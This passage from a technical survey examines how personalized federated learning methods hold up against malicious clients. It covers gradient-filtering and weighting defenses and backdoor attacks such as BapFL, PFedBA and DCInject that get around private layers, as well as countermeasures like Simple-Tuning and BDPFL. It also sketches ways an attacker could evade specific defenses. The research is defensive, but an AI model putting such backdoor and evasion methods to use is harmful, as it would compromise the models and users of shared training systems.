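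Werner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm only for the case without attackers, where it is of the order of σ²/n + σ⁴/Δ². Managoli and colleagues, by contrast, include attackers. Their upper bound on the error, for a mixture of normal distributions in which each client has one observation with variance 1, stops growing once the clusters are far enough apart. The server first discards observations that have few others within a set distance. That distance depends on the noise and need not grow with the separation between clusters, so attackers have to send values close to a cluster's center to influence it.

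With very many clients and widely separated clusters, the average honest client's squared error is then at most roughly the ratio of malicious to honest clients. In the example, that is about 0.05, compared with 1 for a client that uses only its own observation. But the average can hide large differences between clients, because attackers can concentrate on one cluster and deny its members any benefit. Those members should then use only their own data. Managoli and colleagues' algorithm therefore also estimates the quality of each cluster's mean, which clients can use to set how far they rely on it.

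### Tests with very large and reversed gradients

Werner and colleagues tested Federated-Clustering against attackers on MNIST. They used four clusters, each with 50 honest clients and 50 attackers, and labeled the images differently in each cluster, so the same image could have four correct labels. The attackers sent either very large gradients or gradients with the opposite sign. Federated-Clustering reached high accuracy under both attacks, while a single model trained by federated averaging did badly.

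Attackers made up half of all clients in this test and outnumbered each honest cluster four to one. The result is encouraging because this appears to be well outside the theorem's condition that β be at most of the order of p. But the baseline was weak, since a single averaged model has no protection against large gradients and could not have suited four clusters with conflicting labels even without an attack.

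The attacks were also the kind that a distance threshold handles best. A very large gradient always falls outside the radius. The distance between a gradient and its reversed copy is twice the gradient's length, so the reversed copy also falls outside until the gradient shrinks to less than half the radius.

In their analysis, Werner and colleagues identified a worse attacker but did not test it. This attacker places its gradient just inside the radius around the client's estimate. With 200 attackers and 50 honest peers, the attackers could supply 80 percent of the gradients a client accepts, and the estimate would settle four-fifths of the way from the peers' average to the attackers' value. The attackers could also tailor this value to each victim, as in Allouah and colleagues' algorithm.

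### Choosing the radius, and what clients reveal

The recommended radius depends on σ, Δ and p, which a client would not normally know. In the main MNIST experiments, Werner and colleagues instead set the radius at the 20th percentile of the gradients' distances from the estimate. This is sensible when each cluster contains a quarter of the clients and nobody attacks. In the attack test, however, each cluster's honest members were only 12.5 percent of all clients. With the same setting, a client would accept 80 gradients, of which at most 50 could come from honest members of its own cluster. A percentile also always admits the same number of gradients, so attackers could supply all of them by sending the gradients closest to the estimate.

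A cautious client could choose a lower percentile, and so a smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, with four clusters of five clients and no attackers, Werner and colleagues found that a smaller radius did not substantially reduce accuracy. Similar tests with attackers just inside the radius would show whether a smaller radius is also a good defense.

*Adaptive collaboration* has each client give zero weight, at each step, to any peer whose gradient differs from its own by at least the length of its own gradient. This is attractive as a defense because any gradient that passes the test points less than 90 degrees away from the client's own, so a small enough step against it still reduces the client's loss. As the client approaches its optimum, its gradient shrinks and the threshold shrinks with it, so the client accepts fewer peers until it trains alone.

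This protection requires exact gradients, though, and real clients have only noisy estimates. The method also gives more weight to peers with less noisy gradients, and in practice it may estimate noise from their batch sizes, which an attacker could exaggerate. Kiselman and Levy (2026) take a similar approach in *SP-CACW*, choosing weights that minimize a bound on one target client's error. A peer whose bias outweighs its help in reducing noise can get zero weight. They present this as protection against harm from clients with different data and do not claim a guarantee against attackers.

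All of these methods require someone to see individual gradients, which can reveal a good deal about the data behind them. In ordinary federated learning, a client sees only the global model. Federated-Clustering sends every client's model to every other client, and a malicious client can ask the others for their gradients at any model it likes. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the method compromises privacy and leave stronger protection to future work.

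Adding random noise to each gradient, a common privacy protection, would weaken the defense by increasing σ. Doubling σ doubles the attack term in the bound, quadruples the sampling term and multiplies the overhead of finding peers by eight. Encryption that reveals only the sum of the gradients would make the defense unworkable, because the client needs the distance to each one.

### FedCAP: a customized average from the server

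FedCAP, which Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the choice of peers to the server. Clients do not see one another's models, and the number of messages stays of the order of N. One round works as follows:

1. The server builds a customized model for each client, a weighted average of the models that clients returned in the previous round.
2. The client trains this model on its own data and returns the change. It also trains a personal model, which Ditto's squared penalty pulls toward the customized one.
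3. The server adds the change back to the customized model and subtracts the global model, the ordinary average of all clients' models. The result is a calibrated update.
4. If a calibrated update is longer than a fixed limit, the server permanently removes the client that sent it.

Calibration is necessary because clients start each round from different models, so their updates are not directly comparable. It also helps against attackers who scale up their updates. The server weights clients by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an update. But calibration adds the unscaled difference between the customized and global models, so scaling an update usually changes the direction of the calibrated result.

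A client's own model gets a fixed weight of 10 to 30 percent. The server divides the rest among the other clients in proportion to e^(αs), where s is the cosine similarity between their calibrated updates and the client's, and α is a scale factor. With α = 10, a peer whose similarity is 0.5 lower gets about 150 times less weight. With α = 2, the value Li, Wang and colleagues used for recognizing activities such as walking from sensor data, it gets only 2.7 times less, and even an update in exactly the opposite direction gets 1/55 of the weight of a perfectly aligned one. Because no client ever gets zero weight, the limit on length is essential. Without it, a single attacker with a large enough model could ruin everyone's average.

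Li, Wang and colleagues expect most attackers to exceed this limit eventually. Malicious clients resemble one another, so the server builds their customized models mostly from other malicious models. These customized models get worse each round, and the updates grow longer.

### How FedCAP did under attack

The threat model covers untargeted attacks by fewer than half of the clients and excludes backdoors. In the tests, 30 percent of clients were malicious by default. Attackers know the malicious clients' data, updates and training rules, and in a harder version they also know everything about the honest clients.

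The table shows average accuracy on honest clients, in percent, and the share of attackers that FedCAP failed to remove. CIFAR-10 was split among 20 clients with two classes each. EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters, was split among 100 clients in three groups. In the LIE attack ("a little is enough"), malicious clients shift each parameter by a limited number of standard deviations from the mean. In the IPM attack (inner product manipulation), they try to make the combined update point against the honest average.

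| Dataset and attack | Averaging | Median | Larger of two clusters | FedCAP | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LIE | 80.9 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 77.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, IPM | 11.0 | 75.1 | 42.0 | 84.3 | 0% |
| EMNIST, LIE | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 85.2 | 63% |
| EMNIST, Min-Max | 76.9 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 23% |
| EMNIST, IPM | 2.9 | 65.9 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 7% |

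Without an attack, FedCAP reached 85.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.6 percent on EMNIST, so no attack in the table lowered its accuracy by more than two points. It also removed no honest clients in the reported tests.

FedCAP missed every LIE attacker on CIFAR-10 and on the activity data because their updates never became long enough to exceed the limit. Li, Wang and colleagues credit the customized weights with protecting honest clients anyway. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence, since plain averaging still reached 80.9 percent accuracy and the attack evidently did little damage. The EMNIST result is much stronger evidence, because FedCAP missed 19 of 30 attackers there and still reached 85.2 percent, while the accuracy of the other rules in the table collapsed.

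Calibration provided most of the protection in some cases. Under the Min-Max attack on CIFAR-10, customized averages alone gave 48.8 percent accuracy, and adding calibration raised this to 83.5 percent. Adding Ditto's penalty raised it by another half point. Ditto's penalty without customized averages gave 79.3 percent under Min-Max but 11 percent under IPM.

These attackers did not design their updates to evade FedCAP. An attacker that did could keep its calibrated update just below the length limit and point it in a direction similar to a chosen victim's, which would give it substantial weight without risking removal. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because calibration makes attackers' knowledge of the updates outdated and because each client has a different customized model. Customized models do make it harder to harm every client at once, but an attacker may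 want to harm only one group. The researchers leave adaptive attacks and a fuller theoretical analysis to future work, so FedCAP has stronger test results than Federated-Clustering but no comparable guarantee.

### LIGHTYEAR: judging peers by how their models behave

Two models can have similar parameters and make very different predictions, so LIGHTYEAR has each client run its peers' models on its own validation data. *Don't Reach for the Stars* (Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) introduced the method and tested it on two datasets. Konstantin and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to five datasets and used a new score for comparing models. This later version is probably the closest recent competitor to FedCAP, with the added advantage that it can cope with a malicious majority.

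There is no server, and every client sends its model to every other. For each model it receives, a client calculates how similarly the model's outputs on each pair of the client's validation examples would respond to small changes in the network's last layer. The results form a table of numbers called a neural tangent kernel. The agreement score is the similarity between a peer's table and the client's own, after centering and rescaling, and is 1 when the two have the same pattern.

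The client accepts peers with a score of at least 0.6 and moves its model toward their plain average. It moves 95 percent of the way in the first round, but only about 8 percent by the fiftieth. Konstantin and colleagues added this decay to stabilize training. It should also limit attackers who behave well at first and attack later.

In the comparison that included Ditto, only LIGHTYEAR remained stable on all five datasets, even when most clients were faulty or when faulty clients changed their type of fault between rounds. Faulty and honest models had clearly separate scores. Honest models had their lowest scores on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which each client was a different hospital, so a stricter threshold could have excluded useful peers there.

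However, the federations were very small, and none of the attackers tried to get a good agreement score. The way the score works suggests that this could be easy. In most networks, the last layer multiplies a set of features by weights to produce a raw score for each class. How much these raw scores change when the weights change depends on the features but not on the weights' current values. If the client calculates its tables from raw scores, an attacker can therefore copy an honest model, replace the last layer with anything, and keep the honest model's agreement score. A single such model could do unlimited damage, because the client takes a plain average of the models it accepts.

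The faults in the tests changed the whole network, so they would not have exposed this weakness. A client could guard against it by also checking each model's accuracy on its validation data. Konstantin and colleagues chose not to rely on accuracy alone because it may be uninformative for models that are still training.

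## Keeping part of the model private, and the evidence from backdoor tests

The methods described so far let a client decide how much to learn from others, or which others to learn from. In partial model-sharing, clients instead share only a fixed set of the network's layers. Each client keeps the rest on its own device, where no attacker can change them directly.

Researchers have tested this design mainly against backdoors, which are a harder test of personalization than attacks on accuracy because the victim's model keeps working well on the victim's own data. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, found that private layers stopped most backdoors. Attackers who plan for personalization have since succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against the same methods.

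### Two ways to split a network

FedRep divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into features, and a classifier, the last layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. In each round, a chosen client does the following:

1. It downloads the current extractor and attaches its own classifier.
2. It holds the extractor fixed and trains the classifier on its own data.
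3. It holds the classifier fixed and trains the extractor.
4. It sends back only the extractor, which the server averages with the others.

FedPer, a closely related method, trains both parts at once. Toso and colleagues' method divides the network in the same way but uses robust aggregation for the shared part, whereas FedRep uses plain averaging.

FedBN keeps the batch normalization layers private, which are small layers placed between the others throughout a network. Each one standardizes a signal x with a running mean μ and standard deviation σ, then rescales it to γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned. Clients share everything else, including the classifier.

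### Why private layers might stop a backdoor

A backdoor works only if the extractor turns the trigger into a distinctive pattern of features and the classifier connects that pattern to the attacker's class. Under FedRep, a malicious client can spread the feature pattern through the shared extractor, but the connection to the attacker's class stays in its own classifier. An honest client trains its classifier only on clean images, so its training does not reward that connection.

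Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, tested this by training one clean and one backdoored model on MNIST, splitting each into an extractor and a classifier, and swapping the parts. The attack success rate was 100 percent when a clean extractor was paired with the backdoored classifier, but only 10 percent when the backdoored extractor was paired with the clean classifier. An entirely clean model also scored 10 percent, presumably because about a tenth of the test digits belonged to the attacker's target class.

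FedBN shares the classifier, so it needs a different explanation. Qin and colleagues suggest that private normalization layers change the signals at every level of the network. Features that respond to the trigger in the attacker's copy may then not respond in an honest client's. This can work only if the clients' normalization layers differ, which requires their data to differ.

Neither explanation covers the case where the shared layers give triggered images the features of ordinary images in the attacker's class. Honest classifiers classify images by their features, so every one of them will then assign the triggered images to that class, even without having been trained on the trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' exchange, nobody had trained the backdoored extractor to do this.

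### Six methods and one occasional attacker

Qin and colleagues ran 600 experiments, testing four backdoor attacks against six personalization methods. FedRep and FedBN share part of the model. The other four share all of it:

- Ditto, which pulls each personal model toward the global one.
- pFedMe, which uses a similar penalty but builds the global model from the personal ones.
- FedEM, in which each client mixes several shared models in its own proportions.
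- Fine-tuning, in which each client continues to train the finished global model on its own data.

Only one client was malicious. It took part in every tenth round and could change its data but not how it trained. The server chose 10 of 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and 20 of 200 on FEMNIST, so the attacker supplied one in 100 updates on CIFAR-10 and one in 200 on FEMNIST. Three of the four attacks added a mark to images: a small patch, a faint picture blended over the whole image or a faint wave pattern. The fourth, an edge-case attack, used naturally rare images, such as photographs of one airline's planes.

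Even this weak attacker often succeeded against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, the blended trigger succeeded 97.5 percent of the time and the patch 89.2 percent. Ditto lowered these rates only to 95.6 and 85.1 percent, and neither FedEM nor fine-tuning improved robustness. FedRep kept the blended trigger's success rate below 20 percent and the other attacks' rates below 10 percent, which on CIFAR-10 is probably close to the rate for a clean model. FedBN kept all four attacks below 20 percent on ResNet-18.

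Standard defenses for a single global model did worse. Against the blended trigger, tight clipping, added noise and Krum all reduced the attack success rate, but they also greatly lowered accuracy. Multi-Krum lowered accuracy less but failed to stop the backdoor.

pFedMe at first looked like an exception among the methods that share everything. Qin and colleagues traced its advantage to how rarely a client updates the global model during local training. When they doubled the number of passes over the local data from three to six, the attack success rate rose by 15 percent.

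They conclude that robustness increases with the degree of personalization. I doubt the degree of personalization is the right measure, because Ditto gives each client an entire private model while FedRep keeps only one layer private. It seems to matter more whether a client can pick up both links of the backdoor from others. Ditto's penalty pulls every layer of the personal model toward a global model that contains both links.

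### Which layers did the work

To find the source of FedRep's protection, Qin and colleagues plotted the features that the shared extractor produced for training images from the attacker and four honest clients. Most of the triggered images formed a single cluster, so the extractor had learned to recognize the trigger. The protection therefore had to come from the private classifiers.

They repeated the blended attack on FedBN with CIFAR-10 spread evenly among clients. The attack success rate rose, and on ResNet-18 the protection disappeared. This fits their explanation, since clients with similar data end up with similar normalization layers. So FedBN, unlike robust aggregation, appears to benefit from differences between honest clients.

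The learned parameters γ and β mattered more for protection than the running statistics μ and σ. Keeping only γ and β private protected even better than FedBN but reduced accuracy somewhat on ResNet-18. Keeping only μ and σ private let the attack success rate rise to 90 percent on that network.

Qin and colleagues found no comparable fix for Ditto. When they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.01, the blended attack succeeded only slightly less often, and the personal models learned much more slowly.

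### Clean data neither reveals nor removes a backdoor

Suppose a backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one on every image without the trigger. An honest client's data contains no triggered images, so both models have the same loss and accuracy on it. The client therefore can't distinguish the two models by testing accuracy on its data, however much it has.

Actual backdoors come close to this. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) measured FedRep's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 92.2 percent with no attack and 92.3 percent with a backdoor that worked 99.4 percent of the time. Cruder attacks can lower accuracy noticeably. On the same dataset, model replacement cut the accuracy of fine-tuned models from 90.3 to 84.4 percent. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, although a sudden drop is a warning sign.

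This is a problem for most of the schemes described so far. Clients that use validation data to choose a cluster's model, λ or the collaboration level c can avoid a model that performs badly on their own task. But those data give them no reason to avoid a backdoored model, and they may well prefer it if it is otherwise the most accurate.

For the same reason, ordinary training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Once a model fits the client's data, its gradient on that data is small, regardless of how it responds to the trigger. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the small network for up to 50 passes over each client's data, but the attack success rate stayed the same. They suggest that clients have too few clean examples, and that backdoors planted with very little poisoned data are hard to remove by fine-tuning.

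Their own defense, Simple-Tuning, is based on FedRep's private classifier. After federated training, each client resets its classifier to random values and trains it for ten passes over its own data, leaving the other layers unchanged. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Model | Trigger | Before | Classifier fine-tuned | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, averaging | Patch | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
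| ResNet-18, averaging | Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | Patch | 85.1 | 86.2 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | Blended | 95.6 | 95.7 | 47.1 |
| Small network, averaging | Patch | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Small network, averaging | Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |
| Small network, Ditto | Patch | 71.2 | 72.6 | 5.6 |
| Small network, Ditto | Blended | 76.8 | 77.1 | 17.4 |

Simple-Tuning lowered the attack success rate by 56.6 percentage points on average. It also raised clean accuracy by one to five points, except with Ditto on the small network, where accuracy fell by about a point. Training the same classifier without first resetting it had almost no effect, so the reset is what breaks the connection between the trigger and the attacker's class.

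The results on ResNet-18 are less reassuring, because the new classifiers still assigned up to 47 percent of triggered images to the attacker's class despite never having seen a trigger. The shared layers had evidently already made many of those images look like that class, though the attacker had not intended this.

### Attackers who expect personalization

Attackers in later studies had more power than the single malicious client in Qin and colleagues' study. They controlled their own training process as well as their data, but they could not see or change anything on honest clients' devices.

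In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked FedPer. Two of the 50 clients were malicious, and once the attack began, both were among the five that took part in each round. They designed the attack to put the whole backdoor into the shared layers, so that it would work with many different classifiers. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time on MNIST, 81 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 59 percent on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, attackers who only poisoned their data succeeded 14 percent of the time. Private classifiers therefore blocked the simple attack, but it was wrong to assume that differences between them would block every backdoor.

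Those differences still help. When clients held very different mixtures of classes, BapFL's success rate fell to 47 percent on MNIST and 18 percent on CIFAR-10. When their data was fairly similar, the rates were almost 100 and 68 percent. Sharing fewer layers also weakened the ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, sharing six of the network's 11 layers instead of seven cut their success by more than 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about one point. The 59 percent for BapFL was measured with six shared layers.

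BapFL was nearly as effective with one malicious client in every round as with two, and the single client achieved success rates of 90, 74 and 54 percent on the three datasets. It became much less effective when the attackers attacked only every 16th round, although a version with scaled-up updates still succeeded 84 percent of the time on MNIST.

Ye and colleagues then tried six defenses on MNIST. Simple-Tuning lowered BapFL's success rate only from 94 to 89 percent, as expected if the shared layers already contain nearly the whole backdoor. Median aggregation reduced it to 47 percent and Multi-Krum to 9 percent. When the attackers also kept their updates close to ordinary ones, the rate against Multi-Krum rose to 71 percent.

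PFedBA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, targets a different assumption, that a model forgets the trigger as its owner trains it on clean data. The attack chooses a trigger that fits the ordinary task, so that learning the task tends to preserve the backdoor. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious. They could pool their data but knew nothing about the honest clients, the server or the defenses in use.

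PFedBA succeeded at least 82 percent of the time against all ten personalization methods that Lyu and colleagues tested, on three image datasets and one network traffic dataset. Against FedRep, the rates ranged from 93 to 100 percent. Four server defenses, including Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, made little difference. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the rate against FedRep stayed between 87 and 92 percent. Two defenses that clients apply to their own models did somewhat better, but PFedBA still succeeded at least 70 percent of the time against every method.

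In these tests, FedBN and fine-tuning had the same accuracy and attack success, to the first decimal, in 11 of 14 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The private normalization layers apparently had no effect in most of those runs, so the FedBN results may not be an independent check.

Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026), in *DCInject*, tested FedBN separately, again with ten malicious clients among 100. Their attack changes properties of the whole image rather than adding a patch, and its two versions succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time on four image datasets. They compared it with Bad-PFL, a 2025 attack that exploits the natural features of a class and succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time. Bad-PFL casts doubt on the assumption that clean training will erase what the trigger relies on, because a client needs those natural features for its own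 task.

DCInject was meant to refute the assumption that differences between personal models dilute a backdoor. An ordinary patch refuted it almost as well, with success rates of 92 to 98 percent. The two attacks differed more after Birhan and colleagues applied I-BAU, a method for unlearning backdoors, to models trained on CIFAR-10. On one network, the patch's success rate fell from 98 to 59 percent, while that of the stronger version of DCInject fell only from 98 to 90 percent.

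The table compares the attacks with ordinary attacks from the same tests. In the ordinary attacks, malicious clients simply trained on triggered data. Each range covers the datasets in that test.

| Attack | Method attacked | Average malicious share of updates | Success rate | Success of an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BapFL | FedPer | 40% | 59–94% | 14% (MNIST only) |
| PFedBA | FedRep | 10% | 93–100% | 29–85% |
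| PFedBA | Ditto | 10% | 95–100% | 39–96% |
| Bad-PFL | FedBN | 10% | 92–99% | 92–98% |
| DCInject | FedBN | 10% | 94–100% | 92–98% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack succeeded 60 percent of the time against FedRep in Lyu and colleagues' tests, and 95 percent of the time against FedBN in Birhan and colleagues' tests. Ye and colleagues also found that FedBN gave negligible protection against attackers who only poisoned their data. Qin and colleagues' attacker supplied only 1 percent of the updates on CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of the difference. Lyu and colleagues also used a larger trigger.

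These later results also weaken the idea that FedBN is safe when clients' data differ. Birhan and colleagues varied the data from very uneven to nearly uniform, and the stronger version of DCInject succeeded about 96 or 97 percent of the time throughout. FedRep's private classifier has resisted attacks better, at least when attackers do not plan for it.

### Two defenses from 2025

Like FedPer, FL-PLAS keeps each client's classifier private, but Zhang and colleagues designed it for federations in which most clients are malicious. They tested it with 100 clients, 30 active in each round. When 90 percent of the clients were malicious, attacks that added a mark succeeded 10 percent of the time on MNIST, 5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for plain averaging with no attack.

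A semantic attack, which mislabeled green cars as birds without adding any mark, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The edge-case attack succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent against plain averaging. Honest clients probably have few or no examples of such rare images, so their classifiers have little basis for labeling them correctly.

These results extend Qin and colleagues' finding to a much larger share of attackers, but the attackers still did not adapt to the defense. Zhang and colleagues did not test FL-PLAS against BapFL or PFedBA, which is a serious omission because BapFL defeated nearly the same design with only two malicious clients out of 50.

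Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did test their defense, *BDPFL*, against both attacks. Each client trains one model to share and another to keep private. The two models learn partly by imitating each other's predictions. The client also computes heatmaps of which parts of an image most affect each model's answer, and trains the models to make their heatmaps agree. Zhu and colleagues expect this to suppress backdoors because a backdoored model's heatmap may highlight the trigger instead of the object.

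In their tests, three malicious clients were among the ten active in every round. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset | BapFL, no defense | BapFL, BDPFL | PFedBA, no defense | PFedBA, BDPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2 | 2.1 | 98.7 | 3.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.7 | 1.5 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 1.3 | 100 | 6.2 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. BDPFL also kept the success rates of three older attacks below 5 percent. Without the heatmaps, one of those attacks succeeded 13 to 16 percent of the time instead of 2 to 5 percent, and accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower.

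The rest of the method is less clear. The comparison of heatmaps gives less weight to deeper layers, where Zhu and colleagues expect backdoors to be. They say this reduction applies when the personal model learns from the shared one, but in their formulas it applies when the shared model learns from the personal one.

BapFL and PFedBA were designed to survive personalization, not to evade BDPFL. Zhu and colleagues also tried four existing triggers, some of which they liken to adaptive attacks because they aim to keep a backdoored model's heatmaps close to a clean model's. These succeeded 1 to 4 percent of the time against BDPFL, compared with 19 to 55 percent against the fine-tuning defense that Qin and colleagues proposed. But no attacker in these tests knew about BDPFL and adapted to it, and FedRep also had strong results until Ye and colleagues designed an attack for private classifiers.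 An honest client also computes its heatmaps on clean images, so it could miss a backdoor that doesn't change the heatmaps for those images, just as accuracy tests miss backdoors that don't affect clean images.

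## Whether a client can tell a different honest peer from an attacker

Skeptics and defenders of personal models agree that when honest clients differ, a server cannot reliably tell an unusual honest client from an attacker. Skeptics conclude that personal models only leave the clients with the same problem, but defenders reply that a client's task is easier because it only needs to find peers whose models help on its own data.

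### Two worlds with the same messages

The skeptics extend the seven-client example to whole federations. Suppose f of n clients are malicious, where f is less than half of n, and the clients fall into three groups whose data require different models. Groups A and B have f clients each, and group C has the rest.

Suppose the clients in group A are malicious but send exactly what honest clients with A's data would send, while the clients in group B are honest. Now suppose the roles are reversed. The server receives the same messages in every round of both cases, so any deterministic rule must flag the same clients in both. If it flags A, it is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of being right in the two cases still add up to at most 1. The server can't even tell whether there is an attack, because the messages would also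 be the same if every client were honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues based their lower bound on this reasoning and turned it into an attack. In their "mimic" attack, all malicious clients copy the updates of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. With five attackers among 25 clients on unevenly split MNIST, accuracy fell to 37.3 percent with Krum and 64.3 percent with the median, while it was 92.7 percent with plain averaging. On evenly split data, Krum and the median both stayed above 90 percent. A server might notice exact copies, but attackers could add a little noise to disguise them.

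Asking clients to show their data would not settle the matter either. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study systems in which a penalty ties each user's model to a global one and any honest user who supplies enough data gets the model they want. They prove that, for convex losses, if an attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that converge, it can also get as close to that target as it likes by running the proper software on invented data, which the system treats as one more user's preferences.

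An attacker that poisons only its training data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that it did the computation correctly. On questions without an agreed answer, such as which words are abusive, it can also claim that the data reflects its real views. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that rejecting such data as an outlier may amount to ignoring a minority. They instead replace the squared distance penalty with an unsquared one, which limits any user's influence on the global model without identifying attackers.

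The argument is weaker when all honest clients agree on the right answers. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (2018) assumes that truthful users may hold different kinds of input but always label them correctly, so if two users label the same input differently, at least one is malicious. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this assumption very unrealistic for tasks such as content moderation.

### Why the client has an easier task

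Defenders can accept all of this. Suppose a client in group C receives models from A and B. The models are the same in both worlds, so they are equally useful to that client in both. Whether A is honest or malicious, the client gains by using A's models if they do well on its data and loses nothing by ignoring them if they do badly.

However, a client can judge usefulness only on the data it has. The attackers in the two worlds behaved like honest clients throughout, but real attackers can behave well on the client's data and badly elsewhere.

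Suppose a peer's model is wrong on a share ρ of the client's inputs that an honest model would get right. If the client tests the model on n independent validation examples, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected (ρ) | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 300 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.005 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
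| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0 (a trigger absent from clean data) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A client needs about 3/ρ validation examples to have only a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that affects a fraction ρ of examples. With Ditto's 8 percent validation split, a client with 600 records would have 48 validation examples and would miss a fault that affects 1 percent of examples about 62 percent of the time.

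Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a single example is enough to expose the fault, and honest models make mistakes too. If honest peers are wrong 10 percent of the time and the attacker's model is wrong 11 percent of the time, a client that compared only the error rates would need about 10,000 examples to tell them apart with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either for the other.

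Testing more peers adds less to the number of examples needed. If ten malicious peers each have a fault on a different 1 percent of inputs, a client that tests them on 300 examples has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one fault. With about 530 examples, the chance falls to 5 percent.

But faults that escape detection tend to be small. With 50 examples, a fault that affects more than about 6 percent of inputs has less than a 5 percent chance of escaping. With 300 examples, the same is true of a fault that affects more than 1 percent of inputs. The defenders' reply is therefore fairly convincing against attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, provided the client also tests the combined model it will use. It is less convincing against an attacker who chooses which 1 percent to spoil, such as the scans that show a rare tumor. It fails against backdoors like those that succeeded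 more than 90 percent of the time against personalized models, because their triggers never appear in clean data.

### When the average hides the fault

A client may also have data that could expose an attacker but miss the attack because it looks only at average loss. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (García Trillos, Akash and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two honest clients, A and B, and a malicious client, C, that has more data. C flips the labels of one class, for instance by labeling every dog a cat, and trains normally on the other classes. A weights its peers' models by their average loss on A's data. C's model fails on dogs, but C's extra data makes it better at the other classes, so its average loss can be as low as B's or lower.

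The more classes there are, the easier it is for a model to fail completely on one class and still match another model's average accuracy. Suppose B's model is right 80 percent of the time in each of 47 equally common classes. C's model can be wrong on every example of one class and still match B's average by being right about 81.7 percent of the time in the other 46.

García Trillos and colleagues therefore add a class-by-class check. For each class, the client subtracts its own model's loss from the peer's loss. The peer's weight is proportional to e^(−10G), where G is the largest of these differences. A peer whose loss is 0.5 higher in just one class gets about 1/150 of the weight of a peer that is no worse in any class.

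The test used 47 classes of handwritten characters and two clusters of clients whose images differed in orientation. Each cluster had 35 honest clients with 500 images each and 15 attackers with 1,200 each. The attackers relabeled the letter O as the digit zero. The table gives averages for honest clients, in percent.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the letter O | Letter O read as zero |
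|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss only | 84.3 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Class-by-class check | 82.8 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| Class-by-class check from round 30 | 83.6 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| Attackers removed, one cluster | 82.8 | 63.5 | 31.1 |

Models often confuse the two characters even without an attack, and the check removed about two-thirds of the confusion the attack added. Delaying the check until round 30 also raised overall accuracy, because the attackers had correct labels for the other 46 classes. This supports the defenders' view that a client can learn from a malicious peer without identifying it as malicious.

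The check requires the client to know what kind of fault to look for, and García Trillos and colleagues say that different attacks may need different criteria. Each client had only 100 validation images, about two per class. If all classes were equally common, about 12 percent of clients would have no images of the letter O and could not detect the attack. An honest peer that has never seen one of the client's classes would also fail the check, so the client would lose its help with the other classes.

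García Trillos and colleagues also prove that training can reach the right model whatever the attackers do, even when honest clients are not a majority. The proof assumes infinitely many clients, a loss that all honest clients share, and a criterion that singles out the right model.

### Short lists and a little trusted data

Learning theory has a more general version of the defenders' reply. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider datasets in which only a share q of the points is real and the rest may be anything. If q is one half, the fake points could be a copy of the real ones shifted far away, and no algorithm could tell which half was real, though it could return an answer for each half.

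A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues prove that this is often possible even when most of the data is fake. Suppose a fraction q of the data is real, and the real data has variance at most σ² in every direction. To estimate its mean, the algorithm can return about 1/q candidates, at least one of which is within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/q)/q) of the true mean. Fake points that resemble the real ones can shift the estimate only a little, and those that differ a lot form separate groups.

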